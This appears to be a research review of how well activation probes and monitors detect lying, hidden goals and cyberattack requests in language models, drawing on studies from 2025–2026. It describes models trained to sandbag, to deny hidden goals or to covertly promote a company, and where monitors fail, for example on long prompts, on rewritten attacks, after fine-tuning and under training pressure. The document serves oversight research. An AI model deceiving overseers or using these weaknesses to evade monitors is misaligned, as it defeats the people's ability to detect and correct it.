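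### Can a monitor read the quantity in deployment?

The claim that a monitor will work in deployment is about the monitor as much as the model, and it asserts decodability under those conditions. Successful decoding there is therefore necessary and sufficient, and the model doesn't have to use the variable that the monitor reads. If a model kept an unused copy of "this answer is false", an alarm connected to that copy would work as long as the copy stayed accurate. Selectivity is also unnecessary, because the monitor may do some of the computation itself. Developers therefore have no reason to restrict it to a linear probe, provided that they test it on new material.

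*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) likewise treats any improvement a monitor gets from activations as predictive value, not as evidence that the monitor has found a causal state.

Deployment is a demanding standard because the events that matter are rare. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains a lie, and a monitor catches 94% of the lies but also flags 2% of the honest transcripts. In a million transcripts, it catches 94 of the 100 lies and raises about 20,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 214 is correct. A ranking score can hide this problem because it averages over all possible thresholds. The relevant measure is the share of lies the monitor catches at a threshold where it rarely flags honest transcripts.

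The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained a linear probe on activations from one layer of a model as it completed factual statements after being told either to be honest or to deceive. They scored each new answer by averaging the probe's output over the answer's tokens, and set the threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary requests exceeded it. Their tests included role-playing, concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

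The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at that threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across answers, although the probe scores whole answers. After they corrected this, the share caught on the role-playing set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Later studies found that these probes often fail on new kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on the role-playing set with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on the other sets. The ranking score was 0.874 for the model's answers when questioned about an insider trade, 0.706 for its reports on its trades and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained on each test set scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information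 was present, but the first probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that the probes can also raise false alarms, often flagging fiction and role-play as deceptive.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collected 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models produced, in seven datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of the datasets. The table gives ranking scores for one of the models, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, about two thirds of the way through its layers.

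| What the model lies about | Linear probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A property of itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column read the state after a follow-up question about deception, so training data isn't the only difference between the columns. The high scores may also overstate how well the models represent lying. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly all the lies in the last row's dataset are denials of knowledge. For Llama-3.3-70B, another of the benchmark's models, checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives a ranking score of 0.916 without any activations. The labels are imperfect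 too. In the third row's dataset, an automated check by Cooney and colleagues disagreed with 34% of the lie labels on Llama's answers.

Al Zami and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds. When they allowed each detector to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they evaluated caught half the lies on any model.

More varied training data and larger probes help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. The falsehoods in them contradict either a well-known fact or something established earlier in the transcript, so the labels don't depend on guesses about a particular model's beliefs. Their largest probe is a small transformer that combines activations from many tokens and several layers.

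The probes were tested on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, an instruction to complete a hidden one as well. Each action was followed by a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No" were compared. The probes' best ranking scores were 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

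This is the strongest evidence so far that probes can monitor agents, but the test was easier than deployment in two ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the test data. On the second set of tasks, they also had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to limit false alarms, and an operator won't always know what to ask about.

Google has deployed probes to detect a different quantity, whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the tests that informed the deployment in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained most probes on short prompts and then tested them under different conditions.

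| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The long prompts contained up to a million tokens, mostly harmless code. In a million-token prompt, a 1,000-token attack has a thousandth of the weight in the linear probe's average, so the probe misses it. The selected probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It still misses many of the rewritten attacks, so Kramár and colleagues recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error rate than either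 alone, though the error bars overlap.

Developers also have to repeat these tests whenever they change the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that rounding the weights leaves most probes intact, while fine-tuning often makes them fail. The signal usually survives but moves away from the direction the old probe reads. A probe's failure after an update is therefore no evidence that the model has lost the information, but the operator can no longer rely on that probe to monitor it.

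### Does the model act on the quantity?

Suppose an auditor finds that a model's state distinguishes tests from real use. To show that the model behaves differently because of this distinction, the auditor has to intervene on the state and get the effect that the hypothesis predicts. Decodability isn't sufficient, because networks carry information they don't use. Linear decodability isn't necessary either, as the C1 network that outputs |b − a| shows.

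A decoder may recover knowledge from an unlearned model even if the model's own later layers can no longer use it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) tested whether they still could, using an auxiliary unlearned model to make a steering vector for each layer that approximates how unlearning shifts the states. Using these vectors to counteract the shift in the target model recovered answers it had stopped giving, while random vectors recovered far fewer. Vectors made from English questions also worked in other languages, and vectors made from Chinese questions did about as well.

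Correct answers produced by steering are stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than a change in behaviour alone would be. A general disturbance wouldn't produce the correct answer to each question, and a vector shared by all the questions is unlikely to contain the answers. The model's later layers must therefore still be able to turn the hidden knowledge into text. The experiment doesn't show that the unlearned model acts on this knowledge without steering. To show that, researchers would have to alter the knowledge during normal operation and predict the effect.

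A vector can also change behaviour without representing what its label suggests. Al Zami and colleagues built "persona" directions by subtracting a model's average state when it played honest characters from its average state when it played deceptive ones. In a small test, steering with such a direction made a model less likely to disclose a hidden fact. But the direction mainly tracked how a reply was worded when it was used to detect lies about knowledge.

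Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on the decision. If an operator plans to prevent a behaviour by deleting a direction, a false positive is the greater risk, because deleting a parasite feature could leave the real cause in place. If an auditor wants to rule out that a model behaves well only in tests, a false negative is the greater risk. A redundant copy of the information could hide the model's reliance on it, and the auditor would then trust the test results too much.

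### Does the model know something and say otherwise?

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the AI may have predicted both the theft and the picture, but people watching the footage will still see a diamond. We would like to train a "reporter" that reads the AI's internal state and tells us whether the diamond is there.

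We can train the reporter only on cases where we know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that translates the AI's knowledge gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. The two are perfectly aliased in training, and the usual remedy of adding examples that separate them isn't available, because people can't label those examples.

Detecting this kind of dishonesty therefore requires an account of what would make an internal variable a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a variable can meet to different degrees.

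- **Accuracy:** on subjects where the model should be well informed, the variable usually matches the truth.
- **Coherence:** its values for related statements fit together, so that a high value for a statement goes with a low value for its negation.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the variable works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model's behaviour depends on it.

Accuracy is ordinary decodability, uniformity is decodability under changed conditions, and testing use requires interventions. Coherence adds a requirement on how the variable's values relate to one another. Researchers can check it without knowing which statements are true, which makes it attractive for the diamond problem. But it isn't enough, because the beliefs of a person who had watched the footage would also be coherent, so a coherent variable could represent those beliefs instead of what the model knows.

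Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much factual knowledge models encode without stating it. For each question they collected correct answers C and wrong answers W, and gave every answer a score S. Knowledge of the question is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbb{1}\left[S(c) > S(w)\right]$$

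External knowledge was measured using the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens, and internal knowledge using a probe on its hidden states. In three open models, internal knowledge was 40% higher on average. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The probe had some advantage because it learned from labelled right and wrong answers, while the model's probabilities also reflect how common a phrase is. Even so, the result shows that a model's answers can understate the information it has. It doesn't show dishonesty, because failing to retrieve an answer is different from denying knowledge of it.

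#### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Researchers can separate lying from ignorance by comparing statements with identical wording. When Llama-3.3-70B replied "I do not know the answer" to hazardous questions in Liars' Bench, 78 of the replies were lies and 112 were honest. Al Zami and colleagues had Claude Opus write 60 questions that Llama could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after each question and took the difference between Llama's average internal states on the two sets.

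This "knowledge direction" separated lies from honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. The lies and honest denials have the same wording but follow different questions, and a text classifier could tell the two sets of training questions apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question.

Hidden goals pose a harder problem, because researchers must first show that a model believes it has one. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. They trained some to believe that the user was female. One of these used the feminine form "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The translation is good evidence of a belief because the model acts on the belief in a task that doesn't mention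 gender.

The table shows the median accuracy of three detectors, averaged over lies and honest answers, so that guessing gives 0.5. The prompted lies come from the same base models when instructed to lie.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

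A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test favoured this method because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge a more general circularity, since researchers must already have some way to detect a lie before they can prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says. Tests may therefore leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

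Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven models of the same kinds and one of their own. They count a model as believing a statement if the context clearly establishes it, the model asserts it once the pressure to deny it is removed, or training required the model to absorb it. On five of the eight models, their probes separated false denials of the model's own goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have, with ranking scores between 0.904 and 0.997. In another test, two models made the same denial but only one was lying, and the score was 0.995. The first test varies the question and the second varies the model, so each helps cover a weakness of the other.

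Part of the improvement comes from how the probes were scored. Cooney and colleagues' figure of 0.52 depends on a threshold set on ordinary requests, and the same probe had a ranking score of 0.75. The larger probes also had little advantage over asking the model directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median score of 0.913, against 0.908 for their largest probe.

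One exception was a model that deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, for which the probe scored only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model didn't necessarily believe it had this goal when they asked about it, and the score rose to 0.93 once the context included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but any such explanation needs evidence besides the probe's score. If we take a high score as confirming the probe and a low score as showing that the model lacks the belief, no result could count against the probe. They did look for other evidence, including from a separate model trained to describe activations in words.

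Their own model had a similar gap. It secretly promoted a cloud company to users whom the system prompt described as business customers, but behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Perhaps the model "believes" it has the goal only when it is serving business customers. If so, an auditor could infer little about one role from a clean result in another.

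#### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

We can also look for beliefs without opening the network. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number could predict how a model would answer many different questions about the same uncertain fact. In one of their three settings, the fact was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. They put 16 prompts to each model about each of 500 cases, asking for probabilities, decisions and bets. Their statistical model gives each case a degree of belief z between 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing action 1 in response to prompt j is

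$$\operatorname{logit} P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z). They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. The probabilities that these models stated were also relatively good measures of z. This is fairly strong evidence of coherence, and less capable models did much worse.

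The estimate of z relies entirely on a model's statements and choices, so a model that lies consistently would appear to believe its lies. The method can still help with the fourth claim if researchers estimate z when the model has no reason to deceive, then compare it with the model's statements under pressure.

Even a correct prediction may not identify a belief completely. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 should both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. After k heads in n tosses, an ideal observer with no initial preference gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). One more head raises the first observer's prediction to 60% but the second's to only 51%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the current prediction the belief's content and define its weight as the number of new observations the belief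 is equivalent to.

To measure the weight, they showed nine models a coin's history with a share π of heads, added m new tosses with a share κ of heads, and fitted the model's new prediction:

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The slopes a and S measure how much the old and new evidence affect the prediction. For an ideal observer, 64 tosses have a weight of 64 whether the text lists them or only gives the totals. Across the nine models, the weight was between 20 and 53 for a list and between 9 and 151 for the totals, and larger models were no closer to 64. When a reasoning step first added the totals to the text, the weight was between 58 and 67 for both the list and the totals.

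Li and colleagues also used a steering vector to make models predict what they would have predicted after seeing a list of tosses. In two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed the effect, but an unrelated passage of the same length didn't. So an auditor who steers a model towards "nobody is watching" and gets the expected answer may have changed the answer without giving the model a stable belief. Giving the model further evidence and tracking its answers would show whether the belief is stable.

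### Does a reliable monitor need a theory of representation?

Developers who build monitors can reasonably say that they don't need to settle these questions. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes failed on long prompts, changed the design and measured the errors again. Hollinsworth and colleagues got their results by adding data and using a probe that relies on few assumptions about how a network stores concepts, and performance was still rising at their largest training set. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" for lie detectors, under which a detector is useful even if it only responds to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Developers can then use other methods to investigate what it flags.

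Tests cover only the conditions someone has thought of, and even a simple theory can help with the others. We can predict with simple arithmetic that a probe which averages over a million tokens will miss a short attack. If two quantities are perfectly aliased in a set of labels, we know before any training that those labels can't separate them. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe what each of 100 directions seemed to encode and kept the 19 that sounded most general. The probe's score on reports of insider trading rose from 0.706 to 0.881 without any examples of that kind, though on sandbagging it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

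Lee and Kondor use a more formal method, which takes a set of probes and removes every direction to which none of them responds. If two models' probes detect the same properties, the remaining spaces are equivalent, and a researcher can transfer a monitor from one model to the other. Lee and Kondor transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B this way without labelled examples from Mistral. A researcher can also see when the shared space doesn't cover what a monitor needs.

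A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the variable it reads, but there is also a theoretical reason to care whether the model uses it. If developers train a model against its monitor, an unused copy of a variable can become inaccurate without hurting the model's performance. A variable that the model depends on is presumably harder to change without affecting what the model does.

The builders have the better argument about misuse, because people can collect real attacks, failures eventually come to light, and developers can retrain the probe. Their approach is much weaker for a capable model that hides its goals, because testers have no confirmed examples and the model might behave differently during the test. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support their "strong hope", which is a claim such as "this model doesn't believe it has goal G" made with at least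 95% confidence. Such a claim requires a reason to expect that the monitor's variable would still track the model's beliefs in untested situations. Lee and Kondor's theory can identify the directions that a set of probes can't detect, but not whether a deceptive model would use them.
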